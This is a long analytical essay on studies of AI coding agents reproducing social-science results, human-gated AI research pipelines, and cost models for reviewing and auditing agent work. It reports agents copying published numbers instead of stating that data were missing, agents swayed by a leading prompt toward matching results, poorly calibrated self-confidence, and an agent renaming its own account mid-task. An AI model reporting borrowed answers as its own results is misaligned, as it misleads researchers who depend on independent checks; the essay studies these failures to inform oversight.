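*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work directly on a computer, where they can read files, install software, run code and respond to errors. The 221 tasks came from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent had to report a particular coefficient or what a plot shows. The agents had the data and code, but no web search or human help.

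Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, answered 93.4% of tasks correctly, compared with 62.1% for GPT-5.3-Codex, running in OpenAI's Codex. If a paper counts only when all its tasks are right, the figures fall to 78.0% and 35.8%. All figures are averages over three runs.

Much of the difference between Claude Code and Codex came from getting other people's code to work. Research code often assumes that certain packages are installed, or refers to a folder that exists only on its author's computer. Claude Code got past such problems every time, whereas Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. When Codex did answer, it was right about three-quarters of the time.

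These agents did not attempt the same papers as the 2024 teams, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both cases researchers had first confirmed that the code could produce the results. It seems safe to conclude that 37% no longer describes what AI can do on this task without help. We can't draw a similar conclusion about finding errors, because Alizadeh and colleagues didn't ask their agents to look for any. If a script contains a coding error, an agent that runs it unchanged will reproduce the published number and score full marks.

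Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that. Both agents got all ten right when given only the replication materials. When Alizadeh and colleagues also supplied the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the number from the paper. In a further test, the researchers added a prompt that encouraged the agent to prefer analyses whose results matched the published ones, and Claude Code scored 70.0% and Codex 60.0%.

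Alizadeh and colleagues present this last result as evidence that a leading prompt corrupts the agents. That looks right for Codex, but Claude Code did slightly better with the leading prompt than with the paper alone. With ten tasks and three runs, the difference between 63.3% and 70.0% is two attempts out of 30. For Claude Code, access to the published answer seems to be what hurt its performance. A group that wants an independent check should probably keep the published results from the agent until it has reported its own results.

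Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, an older test of whether agents can reproduce published results. Both agents got every task right when the titles and authors were visible. After the researchers removed the identifying details, Claude Code's score dropped to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may therefore have got some tasks right because they recognised the papers.

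A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results of its actions. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran many combinations of model and scaffold on 39 tasks from a corrected CORE-Bench. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of them with the Codex scaffold and 51% with CORE-Agent. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had solved 62.1% of the tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues, solved 97.4% of the CORE-Bench tasks.

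How agents respond when code fails partly explains this. Those that found the cause and made a targeted fix succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own. A research group can script a rule that lets the agent repair the original code but requires it to ask before replacing it.

### Working with an agent on 20 papers

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study with people. Five of the authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. At least one person attempted each paper by hand and at least one other attempted it with an agent. There were 25 sessions of each kind, each limited to three hours. The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex, at its highest reasoning setting. Those working by hand could search the web but not use generative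 AI.

The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the sessions with an agent (p = 0.002). The true difference is probably larger, since five of the 25 manual sessions hit the time limit and no other sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the person started the software and the agent did the rest. Although this was a study of collaboration, most agent sessions were closer to delegation. People stepped in during the remaining six, occasionally to redirect the agent completely.

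ChatGPT saved the 2024 teams no measurable time on a similar task. The newer agent helped most with setting up software and running code, the tedious parts of reproducing a paper. According to an AI-assisted analysis of the session logs, agents at least partly resolved all but 2 of the 114 obstacles they met, while people working by hand left 11 of 60 unresolved.

The study didn't measure whether the reproductions were correct. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers beyond the papers themselves, and they deliberately included two papers that earlier replicators had been unable to reproduce perfectly. The timings therefore made no distinction between right and wrong answers. The five participants also knew what the study was for, and they had selected papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their timings also leave out a benefit of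 manual work, since somebody who spends three hours in another researcher's code learns how the analysis works.

The prompt told the agent to stop and ask for help if it couldn't get past an obstacle after two or three attempts. This rule is sensible for visible obstacles but gives less protection against an answer that is wrong without any error message, because agents seem to have a poor sense of when they are wrong. On the benchmark tasks, five versions of the agent succeeded 93% of the time but gave their own answers an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, so an agent's stated confidence is a poor basis for choosing which runs to check.

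### Fixed code and three human gates

In a rerun of an existing analysis, the original authors have already made the scientific choices. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when AI also helps make those choices. It used a newer version of HLER, which adds a third gate between the choice of question and publication. At this gate, a person reviews the identification strategy (the argument for why the analysis would reveal cause and effect) before seeing the final estimates.

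Zhu and colleagues' main experiment compared two arrangements over 200 complete runs. In the constrained one, fixed R code built the samples and fitted the models, and the workflow stopped at the three gates. In the unconstrained one, the language model wrote that code, and the workflow ran from stage to stage without stopping. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared. The researchers set the design, the scoring and the main hypotheses in advance.

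Three reviewers, all economists or quantitative social scientists with doctorates, judged whether each study was feasible with the data, whether its identification was credible, and whether its text and references were consistent with the evidence. A majority vote decided each judgment. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

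| Share of runs | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 83% | 37% |
| Credible identification | 65% | 31% |
| Consistent output | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

All four differences are highly significant. The most common main fault in the unconstrained runs was invented or wrongly attributed references and facts, which accounted for 21 of the 72 failures, compared with 3 of 16 in the constrained runs.

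### Why 35% can fail identification when only 16% fail

The constrained column looks inconsistent. Identification was credible in 65% of runs, so it was not credible in 35%. A critical defect in identification is supposed to make a run a failure, yet only 16% of runs failed.

Zhu and colleagues count a run as a failure if the output that somebody approves or passes on contains a critical defect. If the person deciding on approval spots the defect and refuses to approve the study, the run counts as successful containment. At least 19 of the 100 constrained runs must have had weak identification without being counted as failures, presumably because someone withheld approval. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often people withheld approval, so this explanation is an inference.

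In one run, HLER proposed to estimate whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. The fixed code tested that assumption and found that the groups were already diverging before the scheme began (p < 0.001). The AI reviewers played this down in early drafts and treated a narrower sample as a possible remedy. They took the problem more seriously in later rounds, and the researcher refused to approve the study at the last gate.

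That refusal was a good outcome, and it seems right not to call it a failure, but it also produced no finding. A journal editor worried about flawed manuscripts would want to know how many leave the system. On this headline measure, the constrained arrangement cuts the rate by more than three-quarters, from 72% to 16%. A researcher who wants a usable study would do better to compare the rates of weak identification, which the constrained arrangement roughly halves, from 69% to 35%.

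If we ignore the gatekeepers' refusals and count every run with any defect, at least 35% of the constrained runs were defective, and at most 74% if no run had more than one defect. The figure is probably near the lower end, because all three defects tended to occur in the same runs when the work was unconstrained. Of the unconstrained runs, 63% were infeasible, 69% had weak identification and 71% were inconsistent, but only 72% had any failure at all.

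More awkwardly, the scoring doesn't penalize refusals, so a gatekeeper who rejected every manuscript would have a failure rate of zero. There's no sign that this happened, but we can't tell how much useful work the gates stopped without knowing how many runs were withheld and checking how many of those were sound.

Zhu and colleagues state that the reviewers didn't know which arrangement had produced a run. The same three people judged all the runs, which rules out differences between panels. But blinding must have been difficult for the withheld runs, because only a constrained run could end with a documented decision not to publish. Any reviewer who saw such a decision would have known which arrangement had produced the run.

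### Which part helped, and with which data

The constrained arrangement differs from the unconstrained one in both its code and its gates. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more studies on the China Health and Nutrition Survey and the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, which follows adults aged 45 and over. Each cell of the table shows the share of its 20 runs that failed.

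| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fixed code and gates contribute independently, but the evidence is stronger for fixed code. Pooling the cells gives failure rates of 27.5% with fixed code and 57.5% with model-written code, and of 32.5% with gates and 52.5% without. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.01 for the code and p ≈ 0.12 for the gates, so the difference between having gates and not having them could fairly easily be chance. The scoring also favors gates, because a refusal can only lower the number of failures.

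The two measures may also reinforce each other. Removing the gates alone raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points and removing the fixed code alone raised it by 25, but removing both raised it by 50, 10 points more than the sum of the separate effects. That difference amounts to two runs out of 20, and Zhu and colleagues rightly call the finding exploratory.

It's not clear how the fixed code helps. In the main experiment, the reviewers named data processing or execution as the main fault in only one failed run under each arrangement, even though the model had written its own code in all the unconstrained runs. Zhu and colleagues take this to confirm that deterministic components are reliable, but it could equally mean that the model's code was usually fine. However, the reviewers assigned each failed run a single main fault, so they may have classified a coding mistake under another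 heading, such as text that didn't match the results.

HLER's gates used additional approval agents as well as human decisions, and the unconstrained arrangement removed both. Some of the benefit might therefore come from the extra AI check. Zhu and colleagues also did not record how long people spent at a gate or whether two people would have made the same decision.

The main experiment also covered four datasets, with 25 runs per dataset under each arrangement. Zhu and colleagues expected the constrained arrangement to help most with data that had rarely appeared in the language model's training. They couldn't see the training data, so they used the number of results for each dataset in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, as a rough measure of familiarity.

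| Dataset | PubMed results | Constrained failures | Unconstrained failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 12% | 64% | 52 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 16% | 72% | 56 |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 20% | 64% | 44 |
| Population registers from Liaoning, about 1749 to 1909 | 2 | 16% | 88% | 72 |

The gap is widest for the historical registers, as predicted. The other three datasets show no clear pattern, and the least familiar of them has the smallest gap. The evidence for the prediction therefore comes from a single dataset, where 22 of 25 unconstrained runs failed, compared with 16 of 25 for UK Biobank. PubMed probably also lists few studies of Qing-dynasty households, however often historians have used the registers. It's still plausible that unfamiliar data needs more supervision, which agrees with the earlier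 advice about novelty, but these results are only weak support for the idea.

All of these results come from one language model and a system that two of the three authors had built. Zhu and colleagues expect the overall pattern, but not the exact rates, to hold for other models. They also derive a formula for dividing a researcher's time between gates and general oversight, but don't test it directly in the experiment.

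### Models that specify and fixed code that runs

HLER keeps the language model away from the data processing. Other systems make the same kind of split when turning a scientific question into a workflow. If a model writes the workflow directly, the same request may produce a different workflow each time, and the workflow may not run. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Alam and Roy in which GPT-4o's workflows for the Galaxy system were 93% correct in structure, but none ran without manual correction.

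Balis and colleagues let the model do less. A geneticist might type, "Compare European and African populations in the HLA region", a stretch of chromosome 6. The model only fills in a structured form, called an intent, with the population codes EUR and AFR and the region's coordinates. Ordinary code then builds the workflow from the form, and a workflow engine runs it. The model may fill in the form differently from one run to the next, but the same form always gives the same workflow. The form is also kept as a record of provenance, so a colleague can later check how the question became an analysis.

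The geneticist has to approve twice. First, she sees a readable plan and can accept, correct or reject it. The system then sets up the computers, measures the data and the available processors, and builds the final workflow to suit them. Before the workflow runs, she sees the number of tasks, the storage needed and the expected running time, and approves again.

To fill in the form, the model reads "Skills", plain text documents that experts write. One lists population names and their codes. Balis and colleagues tested the Skills on 150 requests with known answers and counted a form as correct only if every field was right.

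| Model | No documents | Vocabulary only | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.4% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

Most of the gain came from simple lookup tables. With all the documents, every model was right on every request that used exact codes or common names. Even the best model was right on only about 68% of requests that were incomplete or used invalid terms. More guidance didn't always help, since the smallest model did worse with all the documents than with the vocabulary alone.

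Even the best model filled in about one form in six incorrectly, and the engine, like any script, will repeat such a mistake in every run unless the person who reads the plan catches it. That person would probably notice a wrong continent but might well miss wrong coordinates.

The test uses a fairly favourable case. The workflow has 26 population codes, 24 chromosomes and eight named regions, so a form can cover nearly every possible request. Such a form would be much harder to write for the survey reanalysis, where the researcher may need an option that nobody had listed. Claude Opus 4.6 also generated the test requests, which could have favoured it slightly over the other two models, although a genomics specialist checked them. The comparison supports giving a model expert-written documents, but it can't show that the hybrid beats the manual method because it doesn't include scientists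 who specify the workflow by hand.

Sochat and Milroy (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud*, gave the model more to write. HPC stands for high-performance computing, in which many processors share one large calculation. A person writes the plan and the order of its steps. Agents built on Google's Gemini then write the recipe for packaging the software and the instructions for deploying it on cloud computers, and adjust the settings to improve performance. They can choose among 21 types of machine. Ordinary code carries out each step and checks whether it succeeded. If it failed, another agent summarises the error and the original agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

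To improve performance, an agent in this system must first extract the right number from the program's log, which it does by writing a small search pattern. The code checks that the pattern matches something, and then a person must confirm that it matches the right thing. This human check is particularly well placed because it takes a few seconds, the system stores the answer for reuse, and a mistake would make every later round of tuning optimize the wrong number.

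Sochat and Milroy report that the applications scaled linearly, meaning that speed rose in proportion to computing power, and that human experts approved the scaling patterns. This approval is useful evidence that the results were acceptable, but it is weaker than a randomised comparison, since an expert can approve a result that is no better, faster or cheaper than what she would have produced herself. Sochat and Milroy also describe how an agent can go wrong if the surrounding code passes on incomplete information. For example, an agent that is not told that a run timed out may respond with a nonsensical change, such as making the problem larger.

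### Research without a known answer

Somebody can check the results of most of these tasks fairly quickly, but original research usually requires someone to judge whether the result is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

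Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the original authors may be especially strict when judging someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the result fits the HLER experiment, in which credible identification was the hardest standard to meet even with fixed code and human gates. It also supports the division of labour suggested for the survey, where software runs the regressions and a researcher interprets the results.

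The table lists which arrangement did better on each task. The percentages in different rows measure different things and shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Task | Source | Model | Which arrangement did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce published results | Brodeur and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2024 | Human-only (94%) and AI-assisted (91%) about equal, both well ahead of AI-led (37%) |
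| Find major coding errors | Brodeur and colleagues | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2024 | Human-only (1.70 per team), ahead of AI-assisted (0.74) and AI-led (0.23) |
| Reproduce published results with no human help | Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Code (93.4% of tasks) ahead of Codex (62.1%); no human group |
| Reproduce published results quickly | Nadgir and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Person with agent, in about half the time; correctness not assessed |
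| Produce a new empirical study | Zhu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed code with three human gates (16% failures), ahead of the unconstrained system (72%) |
| Turn a question into a genomics workflow | Balis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Model with expert-written documents (83.3% correct), ahead of the model alone (44.0%); no human group |
| Package, deploy and tune HPC software | Sochat and Milroy | Gemini | No ranking; experts approved the agents' scaling patterns |
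| Answer an open research question | Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | The original authors rejected both of the agents' results |

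## Calculating whether delegation pays

To decide whether to delegate a task, a group needs to know how often the agent fails, how much harm a mistake would do, how often a reviewer would catch it, and what the work would cost if a person or a script did it instead. An agent that makes a serious mistake one time in twenty might be well worth using for sorting job descriptions but unacceptable for calculating drug doses.

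### The cost of one run

In the arrangement suggested for building the survey sample, an agent lists every exclusion with a headcount and waits for approval. The average cost of running this stage once depends on six quantities:

- p, the probability that the agent makes a consequential error, meaning one that would change a reported result
- d, the catch rate, or the share of those errors that the reviewer finds
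- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- f, the cost of fixing an error that the reviewer catches
- r, the cost of the review
- c, the cost of running the agent

The group pays c and r every time. With probability pd, the agent makes an error and the reviewer catches it, which costs f. With probability p(1 − d), the error gets through and costs L. The average cost of reviewed delegation is therefore

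c + r + pdf + p(1 − d)L.

Without a review, the average cost is c + pL. A review lowers that cost, and so is worth having, when pd(L − f) is greater than r.

Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.6, L = $4,000, f = $200, r = $40 and c = $5. These figures, like all the others for the survey below, are invented. Reviewed delegation costs $5 + $40 + $6 + $80 = $131 per run, and unreviewed delegation costs $5 + $200 = $205. A researcher who builds the sample by hand spends $300 on labour and makes a consequential error 2% of the time, so her average cost is $300 + $80 = $380.

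The agent makes mistakes more than twice as often as the researcher but is still much cheaper, because the researcher's time is expensive and the reviewer catches most of the agent's mistakes. With the other figures unchanged, reviewed delegation costs less than manual work as long as p is below about 0.19. One stage of a workflow might well stay below that threshold, but whole studies are riskier, and HLER's unconstrained runs failed 72% of the time.

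Veterinary authorities face a similar calculation when deciding how thoroughly to test herds for disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes multiplying the probability of a missed infection by its consequences, then adding the cost of surveillance. Researchers have used this approach to compare two ways of inspecting pork for bovine tuberculosis in Denmark.

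### Weaker reviewers and costlier mistakes

The table shows the average cost per run when the catch rate or the loss changes.

| Catch rate | Loss from an uncaught error | By hand | Agent, unreviewed | Agent, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 380 | 205 | 131 |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 380 | 205 | 207 |
| 0.6 | 40,000 | 1,100 | 2,005 | 851 |
| 0.2 | 40,000 | 1,100 | 2,005 | 1,647 |

If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, review saves 0.05 × 0.2 × 3,800 = 38 per run but costs 40, so it no longer pays for itself. If, in addition, an uncaught error costs 40,000, manual work becomes the cheapest option. Errors then remain in 4% of reviewed runs, twice the researcher's own rate, and the extra errors cost far more than the labour saved. With these figures, manual work becomes cheaper than reviewed delegation once L exceeds 12,650.

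With a catch rate of 0.6, errors remain in 2% of delegated runs, the same rate as in manual runs, so the reviewed agent is 249 cheaper than unreviewed manual work however large the loss. But if a colleague reviewed the manual work and also caught 60% of errors, it would cost about 662 when L is 40,000, compared with 851 for the reviewed agent. When mistakes are very expensive, the best arrangement may therefore be for one person to do the work and another to check it.

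The formula treats r and d as fixed, but they change with the amount of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about software review, where capacity doesn't grow just because agents produce more code.

If a group doubles its runs without adding reviewers, each review gets shorter. If that lowers d from 0.6 to 0.2, the cost per run rises from 131 to 207, even though somebody still approves every sample.

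### Whose loss counts

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar cost model from the worker's side. The worker decides whether to delegate and how hard to check, and redoes the task by hand if she finds an error. Her best choice is manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation, and a small change in her ability can change which is best. The survey figures give a similar threshold at a catch rate of about 0.21, below which a reviewer who follows the formula stops reviewing.

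The researcher considers only the losses that fall on her. Suppose her contract ends before anyone is likely to find a mistake, so that she would bear only 1,000 of the 4,000 loss. A review is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 800 = 24 to her, less than the 40 she would lose in time, so she skips it. As a result, the group loses 205 per run on average instead of 131, even though she has calculated correctly and shows no automation bias.

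Better AI can make this worse. In the model, a worker who is bad at checking may do the task by hand while the AI is poor, then switch to unchecked delegation once the AI is good enough for her but not for her employer. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking reduces the problem, though the effect varies by worker. These results are theoretical. The one example that uses real data, a clinician with an implied catch rate of about 9%, illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

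### When a script becomes cheaper

Suppose a script for building samples costs 8,000 to write and test, then 1 per run, and gives a consequentially wrong sample 1% of the time. Each run costs 1 + 0.01 × 4,000 = 41 on average, which is 90 less than reviewed delegation, so the script recovers its initial cost after about 8,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 89 runs. If the reviewers are so weak that the group may as well skip review, each delegated run costs 205, and the script recovers its initial cost after about 49 runs.

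Eighty-nine samples is a lot for a single study, but a group that builds a new sample for every question, outcome and survey wave could reach that number. If an agent helps write the script and this cuts the building cost to 1,000 without raising the error rate, the script pays off after 12 runs. But if nobody tests the agent's code and it has the agent's error rate of 5%, each run costs 201, and the script never becomes cheaper than reviewed delegation.

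If 100 runs each have an independent 1% chance of error, the group should expect about one bad sample. A script repeats its mistakes, so its 1% error rate is more realistically a 1% chance that all 100 samples are wrong. The expected loss is 4,000 in both cases, but with the script the group has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 400,000.

This makes one good test of the script very valuable. A test that catches 60% of such faults before the first run saves about 0.01 × 0.6 × 400,000 = 2,400. Reviewing all 100 samples separately would cost 4,000. A one-line test that nobody has more than 30 years of schooling would catch the error in which the code 99 became 99 years.

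The loss may grow more slowly than the number of runs. If all 100 samples feed one paper, the group has only one paper to correct, and if someone notices the fault after ten runs, the group can fix it before the other 90.

### Estimating the error rate from an audit

A group can estimate p for the formula from an audit sample, a random selection of completed runs that somebody checks in full. Three errors in 60 runs suggest a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 14%. In the survey example, review isn't worth its cost if the rate is 1%, but is worth about eight times its cost if the rate is 14%.

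A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has yet come to harm. The bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons when n is above 30. At 95% confidence, ruling out an error rate of 5% or more takes 59 clean runs, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299.

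These numbers are correct only if auditors find every error in the runs they check. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula that allows for imperfect tests. If auditors never raise false alarms but find only a share s of the errors, an audited run reveals an error with probability ps, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3/(ns). With s = 0.6, 59 clean runs rule out only rates above about 8%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 99 clean runs. Human-only teams in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues found about 22% of errors, and at that share it would take 271.

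Meletis and colleagues list four things to settle before a disease survey, and these also suit audits well. A group should write down what counts as a consequential error, which runs it is sampling, over what period, and which error rate it wants to rule out. The runs should be reasonably independent, since the group learns much less from 59 nearly identical samples from one survey wave than from 59 different ones. The auditor also needs the records, but of the 24 systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

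Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using the full range of plausible rates, weighted by how likely each one is, and warn that putting the upper bound into the cost formula as a precaution can backfire. In the survey example, 59 clean audits give an upper bound of 5%, at which review is worth about 114 per run. But if every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the audits, the average rate after them is 1 in 61, and review is worth only 37 per run, slightly less than it costs.

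Earlier experience can reverse that answer. If the group starts with a belief equivalent to having seen two errors in 40 runs, the average estimate of p after the audit is 2 in 99, and review is worth 46. The formula should use this average because expected cost depends on the average of p. The upper bound is more useful as a safety margin when the group is considering removing a check.

### Errors over 20 steps

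An agent usually takes many steps in one run. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and nothing later corrects the error, a run of N steps is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ᴺ.

| Error rate per step | Error-free runs after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.26% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |

For a 20-step workflow to have the 5% error rate assumed for the survey sample, each step could go wrong only about once in 390 attempts. With an error rate of 1% per step, fewer than half of runs are still error-free after 69 steps.

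This formula overestimates the number of bad runs when agents repair some of their errors or when errors cluster. If an agent notices and repairs half of its errors, a 1% error rate per step spoils about 10% of 20-step runs instead of 18%. If the same 1% of steps go wrong but all of them fall in 2% of runs, the other 98% of runs are free of errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar pattern, in which runs either go well or fail badly, and treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. In the cost formula, clustering lowers p and probably raises L.

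*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the compounding formula with the results of ten models. On average, they solved 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of tasks four times as long, well above the 34% that compounding the short-task average would suggest. One atypical model, Qwen3 30B, did worse than the formula predicts. It solved 75.8% of short tasks, so it should have solved about 33% of the long ones, but it solved only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to persist with a wrong tool call or hypothesis.

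Agents may not correct many of their errors on their own. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through, or around step 4 of 20. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

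Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so they can't show how often agents recover. An AI model also did the annotation. Still, the evidence suggests that a group shouldn't assume a later step will correct an early mistake.

Researchers also disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk is constant for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting a little over three hours and 95% of those lasting about 44 minutes. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as the task goes on.

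*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, each with a constant risk, the agent fails nearly all the long, hard tasks. Its successes on long tasks then come mostly from easy ones, so the success curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Repeating the same task several times helps to distinguish a falling risk from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Zhao's reanalysis of public data finds some evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models in an older dataset, but the result in the newer dataset depends on how researchers obtained the human completion times.

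*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises teams to measure reliability on their own tasks and to plan for lower reliability than the compounding formula predicts. The advice to measure is sound, and a group can follow it by repeating a few typical tasks from start to finish and estimating p for the whole run directly. Separate batches are preferable because runs launched together may share faults.

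### When to raise, lower or re-test the level

Review is worthwhile if pd(L − f) > r. The product pd is the share of reviews in which the reviewer finds a consequential error, so the group can calculate it from the review log without knowing p or d separately. This share must exceed r/(L − f), which in the survey example is 40/3,800, or one run in 95.

Before raising the level of autonomy, the group should want the 95% upper bound on that share to be below one in 95. This takes 284 consecutive reviews without a consequential error. If the group used the expected share instead, and began by treating every possible share as equally likely, 94 would be enough, but the stricter test leaves a margin for costs that the formula omits.

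A log can also be empty because the reviewer misses every error. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.2, reviewers find an error in only one run in 100, so review appears not to be worth its cost, even though 4% of samples are still wrong after it. The group therefore also needs a full audit before it drops the review. If a full check costs as much as doing the work by hand, the audit's 59 checks cost 17,700. Dropping the review saves at most 40 per run, so the audit pays for itself only after more than 440 further runs. A group that will build only 30 samples should keep reviewing them.

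If the evidence is good enough, the group can move from level 5, where the agent waits for approval, to level 7, where it acts and then reports, and keep auditing a random tenth of the runs. If those audits find a single consequential error, the group should require approval again until somebody has found the cause. The audits are worthwhile because 50 extra reviews cost 2,000, half as much as one uncaught error.

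The group should also bring back the gate and restart the count after a model update, because the old log describes a different system. The same applies after a change to the agent's software, its instructions or the type of data. The group can use the old log to inform its expectations, but can't count those results towards the new 284.

To speed up the re-test, the group can keep an archive of past tasks with verified answers and run the new model on them. In the survey example, the gate is no longer worth its cost when p falls below 1.75%. It would take 170 clean archive runs to support a p below that threshold, and these would cost 850. The agent mustn't have access to the answers. The archive is more useful for detecting a bad update than for confirming a good one, because old tasks may be easier than new ones.

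### Dividing attention between gates and general oversight

Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for how a researcher should divide oversight effort between a gate and general supervision of the workflow. For one block of work, λ is the share of effort spent at the gate. Gate effort is a = ψ_A λ and general oversight is ζ = ψ_Z(1 − λ), where ψ_A and ψ_Z measure how productive each kind of attention is. The agent produces n candidate outputs and selects the best, and χ describes how tightly the candidates' quality clusters.

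The quality of the block is

Q = Q̃ · exp(ζ) · exp(−χn e^(−a)),

where Q̃ is its quality before any oversight. General oversight multiplies quality, while gate effort reduces a coordination burden, χn e^(−a), that grows with the number of candidates. Taking natural logarithms gives

log Q = log Q̃ + ψ_Z(1 − λ) − χn e^(−ψ_A λ).

At the best λ, moving a little more effort to the gate makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

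−ψ_Z + χnψ_A e^(−ψ_A λ) = 0.

Solving for λ gives

λ* = (1/ψ_A) · log(χnψ_A/ψ_Z).

For the invented values n = 3, χ = 2, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2, λ* is ¼ log 12, or about 0.62. A researcher with ten hours for the block would therefore spend about six at the gate and four on general oversight. If χnψ_A is no larger than ψ_Z, the formula gives zero or less, and the best choice is no gate. If the formula gives more than 1, all the effort goes to the gate.

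Only n is easy to observe, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the two productivities. If ψ_A were 2 instead of 4, the gate's share would be 90%, and if it were 8, the share would be 40%. Nobody has measured ψ_A, and an error of a factor of two in either direction covers most of the useful range for the share.

The formula also assumes some of its main conclusions. For example, the result that more candidates require more attention at the gate is built into the equation for the burden. The formula also omits the loss from an error, so it gives the same answer for a classroom exercise and a clinical study if their other parameters match. To use the formula for real decisions, a group would have to vary the time people spend at a gate and measure how quality changes.

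*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* addresses the related problem of what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. In its conceptual model, the expected harm per unreviewed action rises as more actions go unreviewed, because errors build on each other. If that harm starts at 30% of the cost of a review and errors spread at the rate used in the paper's example, the best policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. The model has no catch rate, so it assumes that reviews catch every error.

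### What expected cost leaves out

The average cost of a run can look acceptable even when a rare failure would be disastrous. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes a loss of 4 million, perhaps because the agent publishes confidential records. This adds 400 to the expected cost of every run, more than all the other costs in the survey example together. But ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean audits, so the group would have to base its decision on a guess. It might also be unable to survive the loss, in which case an acceptable average offers little reassurance. Some actions in a physical laboratory raise this problem because they are irreversible.

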